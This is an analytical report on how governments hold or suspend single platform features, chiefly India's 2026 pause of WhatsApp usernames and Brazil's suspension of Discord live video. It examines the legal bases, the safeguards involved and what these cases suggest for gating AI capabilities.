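# Pre-launch holds on single platform features, and what they teach about gating AI capabilities

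## What it means to hold one feature before launch

On 1 July 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) directed WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, not to launch usernames in India until consultations ended "to the satisfaction of the Government". The rest of WhatsApp kept working. Usernames let people start a chat without showing a phone number, and the ministry feared that fraudsters would use them to pose as banks and government agencies, according to The Next Web's *India tells WhatsApp to pause its usernames feature pending consultations* (2026).

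An order like this is a pre-launch hold, in which a public authority demands that a company keep a feature back until the company meets stated conditions. The method appeals mainly because it is narrow, but it also holds back the feature's benefits. Indians use their mobile numbers for banking, government services and much else, so a feature that hides the number from strangers also protects people. The digital rights group SFLC.in made that point in its *Statement on MeitY's Notice to WhatsApp to Halt Rollout of Username Feature* (2026), while agreeing that the ministry's worries about fraud were justified.

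### Features, models and capabilities

A feature is one function of a service that the company can switch on or off while the rest keeps working. A model is a trained AI system, which may be used in many products and features. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as editing photos of real people or making payments, whether or not anyone sells it as a feature.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, shows how a feature, a capability and a model differ. The feature is Wallet itself, which stores a bank card and lets an AI agent in ChatGPT pay for a purchase once the user has approved it. The capability is paying on someone's behalf. The model is whatever system runs the agent, and it also does many other things. OpenAI could turn off Wallet without changing the model, but that might not remove the capability, because an agent that can operate a web browser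 may be able to fill in a checkout form by itself.

### How companies release features in stages

Release means letting people use a feature. Software engineers distinguish it from deployment, which means putting the code on the company's servers or users' phones. The two can happen months apart because of the feature toggle, a switch inside the program that turns a function on or off while the program runs. Toggles "decouple deployment from release" (Tërnava, 2026, *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*).

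When the program reaches the new function, it checks a setting whose value can depend on who the user is. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, the software consultant Hodgson (2017) describes an imaginary team that switches a new algorithm on for its own staff, then for a random 1% of users, whose behaviour and spending it compares with those of the other 99% before opening the algorithm to everyone. A company can also pick its test group by subscription or, as *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) mentions, by region. Some of these settings stay in place for years as "kill switches", which operators use to shut down a non-essential function when the system is under strain.

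Companies built all this for their own purposes, but it also makes a national hold possible. If the setting can vary by country, the company can leave it off in one country and carry on elsewhere. Meta planned to release WhatsApp usernames this way, gradually over months, and to notify users once the feature reached their country, according to *It's time to reserve your WhatsApp username* (2026). Twilio (2026), a communications company that businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp, told them the first wave would come on 7 July, with more countries to follow.

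AI companies also limit where they first release individual features. OpenAI began by offering Wallet only to adults in the United States who pay for the Pro subscription and hold an American card, according to its release notes, *Nota Keluaran* (2026). In June it had left the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland out of the initial release of Record & Replay, which lets an AI agent repeat a demonstrated workflow, according to the notes for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Excluding a country does not by itself prove that a regulator was involved, since payment cards, languages and staffing also differ from country to country.

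How completely a company can withdraw a feature depends on how it delivered the feature. If a setting on the company's own servers controls the feature, the company can turn it off for everyone at once. An app update is harder to withdraw. Developers who distribute through Google's app store can send an update to a chosen percentage of users in chosen countries, but if they halt it, people who already have the new version keep it. They also can't remove a country once the staged release has begun, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. An authority that wants to stop a feature delivered this way is therefore much better off acting before the first users receive it.

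A staged rollout also blurs the line between before and after launch. People in India could reserve a username from the end of June, and a reporter there could see the reserved name in the app's settings while WhatsApp was already activating names for a small number of accounts elsewhere, according to Smartprix's *Reserved WhatsApp Usernames Are Going Live For Some Users*. The sensible test is whether people can use the function that worries the authority. Nobody in India could yet message a stranger by username when MeitY wrote, so the Indian case counts as a hold before release.

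### Four instruments, and the blocking of a whole service

The word "ban" gets attached to at least four different arrangements.

In a pre-launch hold, the authority takes the initiative before users have the feature, so they lose nothing they are used to. But the harm is still a forecast, at least in that country, so the authority has to argue from similar products or from releases abroad.

A post-launch suspension is an order to switch off a feature that users already have. In August 2026 the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, suspended live streaming on the chat platform Discord until the company could prove that it had taken effective measures to protect children and adolescents, as Meio & Mensagem's *ANPD suspende transmissões ao vivo do Discord no Brasil* (2026) reported. An authority that acts after launch can examine how people have used the feature. But it also takes the feature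 away from users who may rely on it, and any harm from the first weeks or years has already happened.

Prior review is a gentler approach, in which a regulator examines a planned feature before release, often at the company's request. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission checks how a planned service will comply with the country's privacy law, and it imposes no penalty on a company that carries out the agreed safeguards (박, 2026, *개보위, 사전적정성 검토 서비스 보호조치 이행 점검*). The company gives up some secrecy in exchange for legal certainty. The regulator does not order the company to wait, but a request for major changes can delay the launch.

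The last of the four is a delay that a company chooses under regulatory pressure. This is a form of geographic withholding, which means withholding a feature from one country or region while releasing it elsewhere. In June 2024, Meta postponed its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Delays like this are the hardest of the four to interpret because the company both makes the decision and explains it, and may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the regulator's role.

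Real cases shift from one arrangement to another. The hold on WhatsApp usernames in India first rested on an order, and then on a promise from the company as well. Within a week of the Indian letter, WhatsApp assured the government that it would not launch usernames until the consultations ended, according to Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Puts India Username Rollout On Hold* (2026).

Blocking a whole service, unlike holding one feature, cuts off all its users. Weeks before the WhatsApp letter, India had temporarily blocked the messaging app Telegram, partly over the same concerns about anonymity, according to South China Morning Post's *India orders WhatsApp to halt username feature over anonymity concerns* (2026). The government said that channels on Telegram had sold leaked papers for a medical entrance exam. The block also cut off the great majority of users, who had never visited those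 channels.

A government can also block a whole app without the company's help, by telling network operators to stop carrying its traffic. But operators generally cannot pick a single function out of an encrypted stream. Only the company can do that, so all four of the narrower instruments depend on its cooperation. A government that has recently blocked one messaging app may find the next app's company easier to persuade.

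| Case | Instrument | Authority | Could users already use the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp usernames, India, 2026 | Pre-launch hold | IT ministry | No, though they could reserve names |
| Discord live streaming, Brazil, 2026 | Post-launch suspension | Data protection agency | Yes |
| WhatsApp payments, Brazil, 2020 | Post-launch suspension | Central bank | Yes, for about a week |
| Naver's AI-personalised search, South Korea | Prior review | Data protection commission | No |
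| Meta AI, European Union, 2024 | Delay chosen by the company under regulatory pressure | Irish data protection regulator | No |

Only the first row is strictly a hold before release. The Brazilian cases are suspensions after launch, the Korean case is a review the company went through before launch, and in the European case Meta itself decided to wait. The first row is also the only one in which a ministry acted. The other authorities are data protection regulators and a central bank, each with expertise and legal powers in its own field. A ministry may act across more fields, but it then has more trouble showing what gives it the power to act.

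### Legal ideas behind a hold

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a platform from liability for what its users post, provided the platform meets certain duties. India's is Section 79 of the Information Technology Act. Such a rule mainly gives a government leverage. Officials can suggest that a company that launches a risky feature is neglecting its duties and may lose its protection. Whether they can also forbid the launch is disputed. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another Indian digital rights group, argues that MeitY is using a liability rule to supervise product design without statutory authority. SFLC.in likewise holds that Indian law does not let the government halt a new feature or require its approval beforehand.

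An interim measure, which Brazilian law calls a preventive measure, is a temporary order that an authority makes to prevent harm before it has finished investigating. Typically the authority must show that the matter is urgent and that a breach of the law looks likely, which is less than it would need to show for a final decision. The order is supposed to be provisional, but it can decide the outcome in practice, because a product that misses its season may never recover.

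Most software can launch without permission, and an authority that objects to a feature has to find grounds to stop it. But where the law requires a licence, as it commonly does for banking and payments, the activity is unlawful until the authority approves it. This is why central banks get involved in disputes about messaging apps. In June 2020, Brazil's central bank had Visa and Mastercard suspend WhatsApp payments, which it had not yet assessed, and it did not have to make a case about messaging to do so.

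A hold can shift the burden of proof to the company without anyone saying so. In ordinary enforcement, the authority must show that the company broke the law, whereas a licence applicant must show that it is fit to operate. MeitY gave Meta three days to explain why regulatory action should not follow, and the hold was to last until the government was satisfied, so Meta had to do the persuading. "Satisfaction" does not specify how much Meta had to prove. A release condition would, because it states the test the company must pass or the safeguard it must put in place to end the hold.

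### The tasks in any hold

Whatever the country and the legal basis, somebody has to do seven things.

1. Learn of the launch. MeitY acted within 48 hours of a public announcement, but companies do not always make one. Readers of 360dialog's *Usernames & BSUID*, a technical guide for businesses on WhatsApp, learned that Meta would open usernames country by country without disclosing the order in advance. The same guide dates the first preparatory changes to March and April 2026, so an attentive regulator could have started asking questions in the spring. Watching everything is out of the question. Tërnava counted 3,442 toggles that developers added to a single product, the software platform GitLab, in about five years, or some 55 a month. Most toggles guard changes that no regulator would care about, which means that somebody must also decide which features deserve a look.

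2. Find a power. SFLC.in asked the ministry to name the exact provision behind its notice. A company may comply without asking, but a hold of that sort lasts only as long as the company values the government's goodwill.

3. State the concern in terms that an engineer can act on. "Fraud" is too broad. The risk that a stranger adopts a handle closely resembling a bank's is something a company can design against.

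4. Set a deadline. WhatsApp had three days to answer MeitY and then, as Free Press Journal reported, three more. Those dates bound only the company. A deadline for the authority's own decision is at least as important, because without one a hold can run on after everyone has stopped working on it.

5. Test the answer. Meta replied to the worry about impersonation by pointing out that it had already reserved usernames resembling those of public figures, government bodies and verified accounts. Someone then has to try the near misses. SFLC.in proposed another safeguard: a person who makes contact by username could send no links, files or media until the recipient accepts the chat. A tester with two phones could check that in an afternoon.

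6. Lift the hold or extend it. Staged release offers something in between, since the authority can let the company open the feature to 1% of users in the country and look at the complaints before going further.

7. Check compliance. During a hold this is fairly easy, because an official can pick up a local phone and see whether the function works. Finding the code inside the app proves nothing, as companies routinely ship features that they have not switched on. Messaging makes the boundary less clear: unless the order covers contact from abroad, a foreigner with an active username can presumably still write to someone inside the country. After a conditional release the work is heavier. Between March and November 2026 the Korean commission inspected six services that had launched after prior review, on paper and in person, and 박 reports that all six had put the main agreed safeguards in place.

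## Holding a feature by letter, as India did with WhatsApp usernames

MeitY used a letter to stop WhatsApp usernames in India, the app's largest market. The ministry did not go to court, and it named no law that allows it to forbid a launch. Within a week, WhatsApp promised to wait. Five months later, the government has apparently not announced a decision.

### The first two weeks

On 29 June 2026, WhatsApp invited people to reserve usernames that would start working later in the year. Meta said it opened reservations early because many of WhatsApp's three billion users would want the same names. This also gave governments months of warning before the usernames started working.

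Indian officials had already argued against usernames in a case brought by Telegram, which went to the Delhi High Court earlier in June to challenge the temporary block on its app and lost. They complained that usernames and hidden phone numbers made it harder for the police to trace the person behind an account, The Next Web reported. WhatsApp was now about to offer the same function to some 500 million Indians, more than three times as many as use Telegram.

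On Wednesday 1 July, the ministry sent its notice to WhatsApp's chief compliance officer in India. The Pioneer's *Govt seeks pause on WhatsApp usernames* (2026) quotes much of it, including the warning that usernames "may materially increase the incidence of online fraud". The ministry gave Meta three days to reply and imposed a pre-launch hold in the meantime. The same day, government sources told a news agency that the government might use "legal mechanisms" to block the feature if necessary, according to ANI's *WhatsApp Usernames* (2026). Officials seem to have seen the letter as a first step, to be followed by something more binding if WhatsApp resisted.

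On Thursday 2 July, the ministry wrote to Telegram and to Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit. Telegram has had usernames for years, and Signal has offered them in India since 2024. The ministry asked both to explain how they prevent impersonation and misuse, according to The Wire's *Signal inclusion sharpest sign of what it's really about*, which relied on a Reuters report. Nobody reported an instruction to switch the feature off, so these notices were inquiries into live features, not holds or suspensions. The outcome was uneven because Telegram and Signal kept their usernames while WhatsApp had to wait to introduce its own.

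The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) thought the letter to Signal revealed the government's real aim. Signal keeps almost no data about its users, and its usernames exist only so that people can talk without sharing a phone number. In the IFF's view, a ministry worried about fraud would have little reason to pursue Signal. A more charitable reading is that a regulator wanting one standard for all messaging apps has to ask them all the same questions, and that singling out Meta would have looked worse.

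A delegation from Meta met ministry officials on Friday 3 July, and the ministry gave the company three more days to reply. The meeting and WhatsApp's promise to wait became public on Monday 6 July through unnamed sources in a news agency report, which Prokerala carried as *WhatsApp keeps 'username feature' launch on hold* (2026). Accounts of the deadline differ. Prokerala reported that it lapsed on 3 July, but an official told News Arena India that the ministry had moved it from 6 July to 9 July.

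Open Magazine's *WhatsApp Usernames Rollout in India* dates WhatsApp's reply to late on Wednesday 8 July, while News Arena India's *WhatsApp, Telegram respond to MeitY on usernames* (2026) dates it to Thursday 9 July. Telegram also replied that Thursday. Neither Meta nor the ministry seems to have published WhatsApp's reply, so outsiders cannot compare what the company offered with what the ministry wanted.

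### No decision since July

The government's intentions then became less clear. On 11 July, *MeitY plans common rules for messaging apps as it opposes WhatsApp usernames* (Gupta, 2026) reported that the ministry was moving to oppose the feature formally and was working on common rules for all messaging platforms. Two days later, a government source said in Open Magazine's *Govt Reviews Messaging Platforms' Username Proposal, Decision Pending* that the ministry was still examining the replies and would decide after weighing the implications against the companies' reasons. The source gave no timeline.

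That statement of 13 July is the government's last dated comment on the feature. As of early December 2026, the government appears to have neither approved the feature nor finally refused it. Whapi.Cloud's undated article *India halts WhatsApp usernames over fraud and fake brands* describes usernames as live in other countries and still frozen in India. Whapi.Cloud sells unofficial WhatsApp tools and is a weak source, but nothing more authoritative contradicts it. 360Dialog's guide *WhatsApp Usernames for Business*, checked against Meta's documentation on 29 October, describes a country-by-country launch and does not mention India.

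The ministry set no deadline for its own decision, which matters more as time passes. In July, a short wait barely affected WhatsApp's Indian users because the feature was not due for months. By December, the company's target of "later this year" has nearly passed, and the hold has become a real restriction, though no one has made a further decision.

After India's demand, Somalia asked Meta to postpone the launch worldwide. This request differs in kind from India's because it covers users over whom Somalia has no authority. Meta did not stop the worldwide launch, which was still under way in late October. *India's tussle with WhatsApp over usernames could set a bad precedent* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports experts' fear that yielding to India may encourage copycat demands around the world. Somalia's request is weak evidence of that, because it is a single request from a small market and Somalia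 might have objected anyway. But other governments can now see that a letter was enough to delay the feature in WhatsApp's largest market, and they can ask why their own citizens deserve less protection.

### The fraud argument and WhatsApp's answer

The ministry was particularly worried about "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police officers or other officials, tell victims that they are under arrest and demand money. Victims can check a caller's phone number by looking at its country code, searching for it or comparing it with a published one. For example, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), messages people on WhatsApp from only two public numbers, according to Whapi.Cloud. If a message claiming to be from the RBI comes from any other number, the recipient can tell that it is fake. People can't make these checks if they see a username instead of a number.

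Indians would probably lose less protection than this suggests, because criminals impersonate people successfully even while their numbers are on display. Whapi.Cloud mentions a case in Hyderabad in which someone posing as the head of a property company obtained 47 million rupees through fake WhatsApp messages. A genuine bank would also still show its number, since according to 360Dialog only personal accounts can hide theirs, and a business's number always stays visible on its profile. A missing number could therefore become a warning sign, but half a billion people would have to be taught to look for it.

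WhatsApp said publicly that it had dealt with these risks in the design. A spokesperson set out the main safeguards in Android Authority's *WhatsApp defends its upcoming usernames amid major fraud concerns* (2026), and Meta had already described others in its announcement. Some of these safeguards would hinder the scammer the ministry had in mind much more than others.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
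|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp reserves the names of public figures, government bodies and verified accounts, with lookalikes | Keeps the most convincing false names out of scammers' hands | The company has to predict every plausible variation |
| Strangers must know a person's exact username, and WhatsApp blocks repeated guessing | Stops scammers from finding victims by username | Scammers who already have a list of phone numbers don't need victims' usernames |
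| Users can add a key that strangers must also know | Lets cautious people shut out strangers who have only their username | Few people may switch it on |
| WhatsApp limits how many new people an account can contact | Slows down mass messaging | A digital arrest scam can pay off with a single victim |
| The app tells the recipient if the sender is new, abroad or in a shared group | Replaces some of what a phone number reveals | The recipient has to read it and understand it |
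| Every account still needs a phone number | Gives the police a number to request from WhatsApp | The victim can no longer give them the number directly |

The measures in the second and third rows don't address much of this fraud. They protect people from being found through their usernames, whereas the ministry feared senders who hide behind one. 360Dialog explains that a person with a username can show it instead of their phone number when messaging anyone who hasn't saved that number. A scammer could presumably still message people from a leaked list of phone numbers, and the victims would see a username instead of the scammer's number.

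Much therefore depends on the first row, and journalists found gaps there within days. TechCrunch, a technology news site, looked for names that resembled well-known Indian people and institutions and found "indiamodi", "shahrukh.actor" and "rbi_verify", among others, according to APH Networks' *WhatsApp usernames are already raising impersonation red flags*, which republished part of the TechCrunch article. The last name is almost identical to the ministry's example of a handle that mimics a financial institution. The test undercuts the spokesperson's statement that WhatsApp was holding back lookalikes of known names. It doesn't prove that WhatsApp would have let anyone use such a name, because no username worked yet and the company could still have withdrawn reservations before the launch.

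SFLC.in asked WhatsApp to publish a policy explaining how it identifies and handles such lookalikes. That would have been a good condition for ending the hold. The ministry could have listed banks and agencies, had testers try a few hundred variations on each name, and agreed with WhatsApp on the share it had to refuse. If the ministry proposed such a test, neither side has made it public.

Sen (2026) raises a different objection in *The WhatsApp Username Saga*, an analysis for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank. People can carry their Instagram or Facebook name over to WhatsApp, and Sen asks whether this helps Meta connect a person's identity across the three services. It may also conflict with India's data protection law, which lets a company use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them. That law might have given the ministry a stronger legal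 basis than fraud, but The Pioneer's account of the notice doesn't mention any data protection provision.

### What the cited provisions allow

The ministry cited Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, several of its 2021 IT Rules, and two criminal offences. The IFF examined each in a statement that The Wire reported, and concluded that none lets a ministry approve a feature before release.

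**Section 79** is the safe harbour. If a fraud victim sued WhatsApp over a scammer's messages, WhatsApp would plead Section 79, and the court would ask whether the company had exercised due diligence. If it had, the victim would have to pursue the scammer instead. The section therefore determines liability for a particular wrong after someone has committed it. Before a launch, there is no user content to be liable for, and the ministry has nothing to grant or refuse under this section.

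**Rule 3(1)(b)**, the most relevant provision the ministry cited, sets out part of that due diligence. It requires a platform to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting certain kinds of content, including content that impersonates someone or misleads the recipient about a message's origin. A company that makes impersonation much easier and does little about it is arguably not making reasonable efforts. But WhatsApp had reserved names and built warnings, and the rule does not authorize the ministry to decide whether those efforts were sufficient.

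Rule 3(2) requires platforms to handle user complaints. Nobody can complain about fraud committed through a feature that does not exist yet, so the rule can hardly justify a hold before launch.

Under **Rule 4**, the largest platforms must also appoint compliance staff in India and be able to identify the first sender of a message when the law requires it (Rule 4(2)). An encrypted service can't meet this tracing duty without changing how it works, so the rules reach further into product design than the IFF suggests when it describes them as mere "due diligence and grievance obligations". But a duty on a running service is different from a power to inspect the service before it runs, and usernames have little to do with tracing, since WhatsApp would still hold each user's phone number. A challenge to the tracing duty is also pending before the Delhi High Court, on the ground that it goes further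 than the Act permits. *Rules and Regulations Review*, from the Indian institute PRS Legislative Research, likewise found that parts of the 2021 Rules may exceed the powers that the Act delegates.

Sections 66C and 66D make identity theft and cheating by impersonation crimes. They apply to the person who commits the fraud, and courts decide guilt. The IFF argued that, by the ministry's logic, the government could tell phone companies to stop selling SIM cards, since nearly every online fraud involves one. India does regulate SIM card sales and requires sellers to verify buyers' identities, but it does so under telecommunications law, which licenses the operators. The comparison therefore helps the IFF in a way it did not spell out, because the state used a law made for the purpose when it wanted control over who gets a phone number.

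The ministry did not cite Section 69A, which lets the government block specific information online through a set procedure. Section 69A would not have helped much, because a feature nobody has used contains no information to block.

These points rest on a constitutional argument. Article 19 of India's constitution protects free speech and the freedom to carry on a business, and the state may restrict either only by law. The IFF reasons that if no law authorises the hold, the ministry has restricted WhatsApp's business and its users' private communication without authority, however sensible its aims. SFLC.in's *Statement on MeitY's Notice Seeking Clarifications on the Username Feature* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the Act and the Rules alone, and adds that a company needs no permission to keep lawful features already in use.

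### The best case for the ministry

The ministry can reasonably defend at least part of what it wrote. It is responsible for the Rules, so it can ask questions and say when it believes a feature will lead a platform to fall short of them. Raising the concern before launch is fairer than waiting for the first victims and then arguing in court that the platform was careless. On this reading, the notice was a warning that WhatsApp's safe harbour might be at risk, and WhatsApp was free to ignore it and defend itself later.

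Reading the letter as a warning accounts for the request for an explanation and the references to due diligence. But it doesn't account for the most important sentence, in which the ministry "directed" Meta not to launch, because a warning leaves that decision with the company. Even as a warning, the letter had limited force, because the ministry can't take safe harbour away by itself. A court would decide that in a case about particular messages.

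The ministry had already tried to close this gap. In March 2026, MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) proposed a new Rule 3(4) that would require platforms to follow the ministry's written directions, advisories and guidelines. Compliance would become part of the due diligence required under Section 79, so a platform that refused could lose its legal protection for everything its users post. Until then, platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a clearly defined legal penalty, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). The ministry called the change "clarificatory and procedural", but the fact that it proposed a new rule suggests that its directions were not already binding.

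The draft was not in force when the ministry wrote to WhatsApp. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that, on 22 August, an official was still saying the ministry might bring this provision into force separately from the rest of the package.

It's not clear that the new rule would have made the WhatsApp hold lawful. The draft requires each direction to name its legal basis and be consistent with the Act, and the IFF's complaint was that the notice cited WhatsApp's duties but no power of the ministry. A rule also can't give the ministry a power that Parliament withheld. But in practice the rule would have made refusal much riskier, because a direction would take effect without a judge's approval, and the company would have to risk its protection across the whole service to find out whether the direction was valid.

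### Why WhatsApp complied

WhatsApp sometimes refuses government demands. In 2024 it told the Delhi High Court that it would stop operating in India if the government forced it to break its encryption, according to Daily Excelsior's *WhatsApp not planning to shut services in India*. Two years later it complied with the order on usernames in less than a week, though that order had a weaker legal basis than the tracing rule it was already fighting.

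The difference lies mostly in how much each demand would have required WhatsApp to give up. Breaking encryption would change the product for everyone and would be hard to undo. Delaying usernames meant keeping a feature off in one country, where it was not due for months, and people in India could still reserve names. A lawsuit might well have taken longer than the consultation was expected to last.

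Refusing also looked dangerous. The government had just blocked Telegram for a week, and a court had allowed the block. The Next Web points to Meta's commercial plans as well. Meta wants people to shop and pay through WhatsApp, and payments need the goodwill of several Indian regulators. It had recently bought a stake in Cred, an Indian financial technology firm, and made Cred's founder the head of WhatsApp. The ministry also addressed its letter to WhatsApp's chief compliance officer, who under the 2021 Rules can be personally liable in some proceedings if the platform neglects its due diligence. Someone in that position is unlikely to recommend testing a doubtful order by defying it.

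Winning in court could have backfired, because the government was already rewriting the relevant law, and a judgment that the ministry lacked the power to stop a feature would have given it a strong reason to add that power. Besides the March draft of Rule 3(4), the government was considering a narrower safe harbour that would make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). That report dates from November, but Meta knew about the March draft when the letter came.

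WhatsApp could promise to wait without accepting that the order was lawful. But once it had promised, it had no reason to bring the court case that would have settled the question. The ministry has kept its hold without having to defend it, and the next company to receive such a letter will know that WhatsApp complied but not whether the order was lawful.

Sen concludes that the government should get better at prosecuting fraud under existing law instead of regulating features, but grants that the intervention was not obviously wrong. Prosecution is the sounder legal route, but it starts after the money is gone, and fraudsters can work from abroad, where Indian police have little reach. A hold with a published test and an end date would have addressed much of the criticism from both sides, though it would still have needed a law authorizing it.

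### The 2024 advisory on AI models

MeitY had tried a similar method on AI two years earlier, and the attempt failed. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, it told large platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. It also told them to label the output of such models as possibly wrong, and to report within 15 days on what they had done. As with WhatsApp, the ministry relied on the due diligence duties in the 2021 Rules. This was a model gate, a rule that a whole AI model may not be released until certain conditions are met, whatever people would use it for.

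Founders and investors protested at once. Within days Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for IT, explained on social media that the requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. Companies could not have relied on the advisory alone for that distinction. Critics called the requirement a licensing scheme that the IT Act did not authorise, as the IFF recalled in its statement about WhatsApp. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

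Because no statute backed the advisory, the ministry had no good answer when people asked what entitled it to demand permission. The advisory also lacked the definitions and procedures that a licensing law normally provides. The ministry had not defined "under-tested", and every AI model is in some sense still being tested, since developers keep finding faults for as long as people use it. Nor had the ministry said what an applicant should submit, what standard the model would have to meet, or how soon officials would answer, so a company that wanted to comply would not have known how.

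Yet the WhatsApp letter had the same defects, and it has held. The IFF regards it as the more aggressive of the two, because it named a single company, set a three-day deadline and barred the launch outright. That may be why it worked. The advisory threatened the plans of a whole industry, including small firms that attract public sympathy, and they all objected together, whereas the letter affected one feature of one rich company. WhatsApp could see exactly what it had to do, and officials could easily check that it had done it. The two cases suggest that a government without a statute can delay one firm's feature much more easily than it can license a technology. But two cases can't settle the point, and the politics of 2024 were different, with a general election weeks away.

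It's less clear that the same threat would work on an AI company. Safe harbour applies to "intermediaries", and the government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that whether an AI service such as a chatbot counts as one depends on what the service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). MeitY could press X over its chatbot Grok in January 2026 partly because X also runs a social network and needs the protection. A company that only sells answers from its own model may have no safe harbour to lose. It would then be more exposed to lawsuits over what the model produces, but the ministry could not threaten to take the protection away.

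## Suspending one function by formal order, as Brazil has done

On 12 August 2026 Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, ordered Discord to switch off live video for everyone in the country. Discord had offered the feature, called Go Live, since 2019, so the order suspended it after launch. The order cited a legal power to do this and gave a way to appeal, whereas India's letter to WhatsApp cited no power to forbid a launch and gave no way to appeal. Discord has contested nearly every part of the order. It lost twice inside the agency before a federal judge allowed adults to use Go Live again on 3 December.

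### The death that led to the order

Discord's users gather in "servers", which are groups with their own text, voice and video channels. Many servers admit people only by invitation. The Go Live feature lets a member share a screen or camera with the others in real time.

On 22 July 2026 a 13-year-old girl in Naviraí, in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul, died by suicide. Investigators say that people encouraged her to harm herself and take her own life during a livestream on Discord, the German broadcaster DW reported. ANPD opened a case on 7 August, explaining in its decision that it does not normally intervene in individual cases but considered this one exceptional (ANPD, 2026).

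The first lady, Janja da Silva, wanted to go much further and called for the suspension of the whole platform. The government separately sued Discord for 500 million reais in collective damages over incidents going back to 2023, according to gov.br's *FAQ* on the lawsuit. The child-rights group Alana (2026) supported the more moderate option of suspending one function, pointing out that police in at least eight states were already investigating crimes on Discord and Telegram when the Naviraí case drew public attention.

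The agency needed more than one death to justify a measure against all users. It cited figures from SaferNet Brasil, a charity that runs a reporting hotline. SaferNet received 406 complaints involving Discord between January and July 2026, up from 264 in the same months of 2025. PPC Land's *Brazil gives Discord 3 days to halt Go Live* (2026) includes these figures in a detailed account of the technical note behind the order. Publicity about the Naviraí case can explain little of the rise, since the girl died only nine days before the period ended. But the complaints concern Discord as a whole, so they don't show how much of the harm involved live video.

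Discord disputes several of the facts. The agency wrote that the girl had broadcast to more than 200 users, but Discord counted 51 accounts that entered or passed through the server over about two hours, not all of them at once (Maffi, 2026, *Discord recorre da suspensão de lives pela ANPD*). The company also says that the grooming began on Telegram and that people advertised the stream on TikTok. These points matter more for deciding who else should answer for the death than for the order, which depended on whether Discord could notice such a stream at all.

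### Duties from one law, urgency from another

ECA Digital, the law behind the case, is Brazil's statute on protecting children and adolescents online. President Lula signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It applies to services that minors are likely to use, including Discord, whose terms admit anyone aged 13 or over. Companies must prevent serious risks from the design stage onwards, and remove and report certain abuse they detect. A decree issued on the day Lula signed the law made the ANPD, until then a privacy regulator, responsible for enforcing these duties.

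The agency's power to act before finishing its investigation came from Article 45 of Brazil's 1999 law on administrative procedure, which lets an authority take reasoned precautionary steps, without first hearing the party concerned, when a risk is imminent. The agency therefore had to argue that a breach of ECA Digital was plausible and that waiting was dangerous. The second point was easy to argue because the harm was irreversible and the feature was still running.

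For the first, the agency relied mostly on a change Discord had made to its own product. Since 2 March 2026, end-to-end encryption has covered all Go Live streams, so only participants' devices, not Discord, can decode the video. The agency noted that this happened just before the law took effect. Discord replied that it had begun introducing the encryption in September 2024. Both can be true, because the rollout could have started in 2024 and reached every stream in 2026. An early start would make it less likely that Discord encrypted video to escape the new law.

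The agency did not treat encryption as a violation, but it reasoned that a company that makes one safeguard impossible has to supply another at least as effective. Discord had two safeguards left, and the agency found both inadequate.

One was an automated system that scores accounts and servers by their behaviour. It gave the server in the Naviraí case a low risk score, far below the threshold for an alert. Discord explained that a lower threshold would produce more false alarms. The agency answered that missing a child in mortal danger is incomparably worse than sending an extra server to a human reviewer. That is surely right for one server, but the reviewers' extra work depends on how many more servers a lower threshold would flag. The agency blacked out the score and the threshold in the published note, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far apart they were.

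The other safeguard was user reporting, and the agency's argument is better here because it doesn't depend on one case. A reporting button may work well in a public group, but it does little in an invitation-only server, where the people who could report a crime may all have joined to take part in it and the victim is often a frightened child who is being threatened or manipulated.

### What Discord had to switch off

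The order named Go Live and also covered any equivalent video feature that used the same encryption and monitoring. It extended to less obvious ways to get the same result, such as screen sharing through bots (automated accounts) and video sent by outside programs through Discord's software interfaces. Discord had to stop people from getting around the ban by renaming a feature or redirecting users through other sites.

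A narrower order would have been easy to evade, but the broad wording affected people who had never streamed to an audience. Discord notified Brazilian users that it was suspending real-time video calls as well as Go Live. Text and audio kept working, so the measure still affected only one kind of function, but it may not have seemed narrow to families who used Discord for video calls.

Discord had three business days to comply and prove that it had done so. If it failed, the agency's board could impose daily fines. Reuters' *Brazil agency orders Discord platform to suspend livestreaming over child safety concerns* (2026) reported that ECA Digital separately allows fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9.7 million) per violation if the full investigation confirms a breach. Discord could restart the feature only after it showed that it had introduced effective safeguards in proportion to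 the risks and the agency gave express permission.

The case file shows signs of haste. The note wrongly dates the opening of the case and a meeting with Discord to 2018, and the decision that opened the case gives the wrong year for ECA Digital twice. These errors don't affect the reasoning. But the day after meeting the company, officials signed the note shortly after ten in the morning and published the measure before noon, which left little time for anyone to challenge the draft.

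### Discord's objections

Discord's first complaint was that the order was premature. The agency had sent it 13 questions on 7 August and agreed to receive the answers by 14 August, but suspended the feature on 12 August. The agency justified its speed by the "pattern of risks" it had found, according to O Popular's *Entenda a cronologia do caso que fez o Discord ter suas lives*. Article 45 allows action without a prior hearing, so the timing alone probably didn't make the order unlawful. It's still hard to see why the agency didn't wait for the answers. Two more days would have exposed children to the risk a little longer, but would have given the agency a much stronger record.

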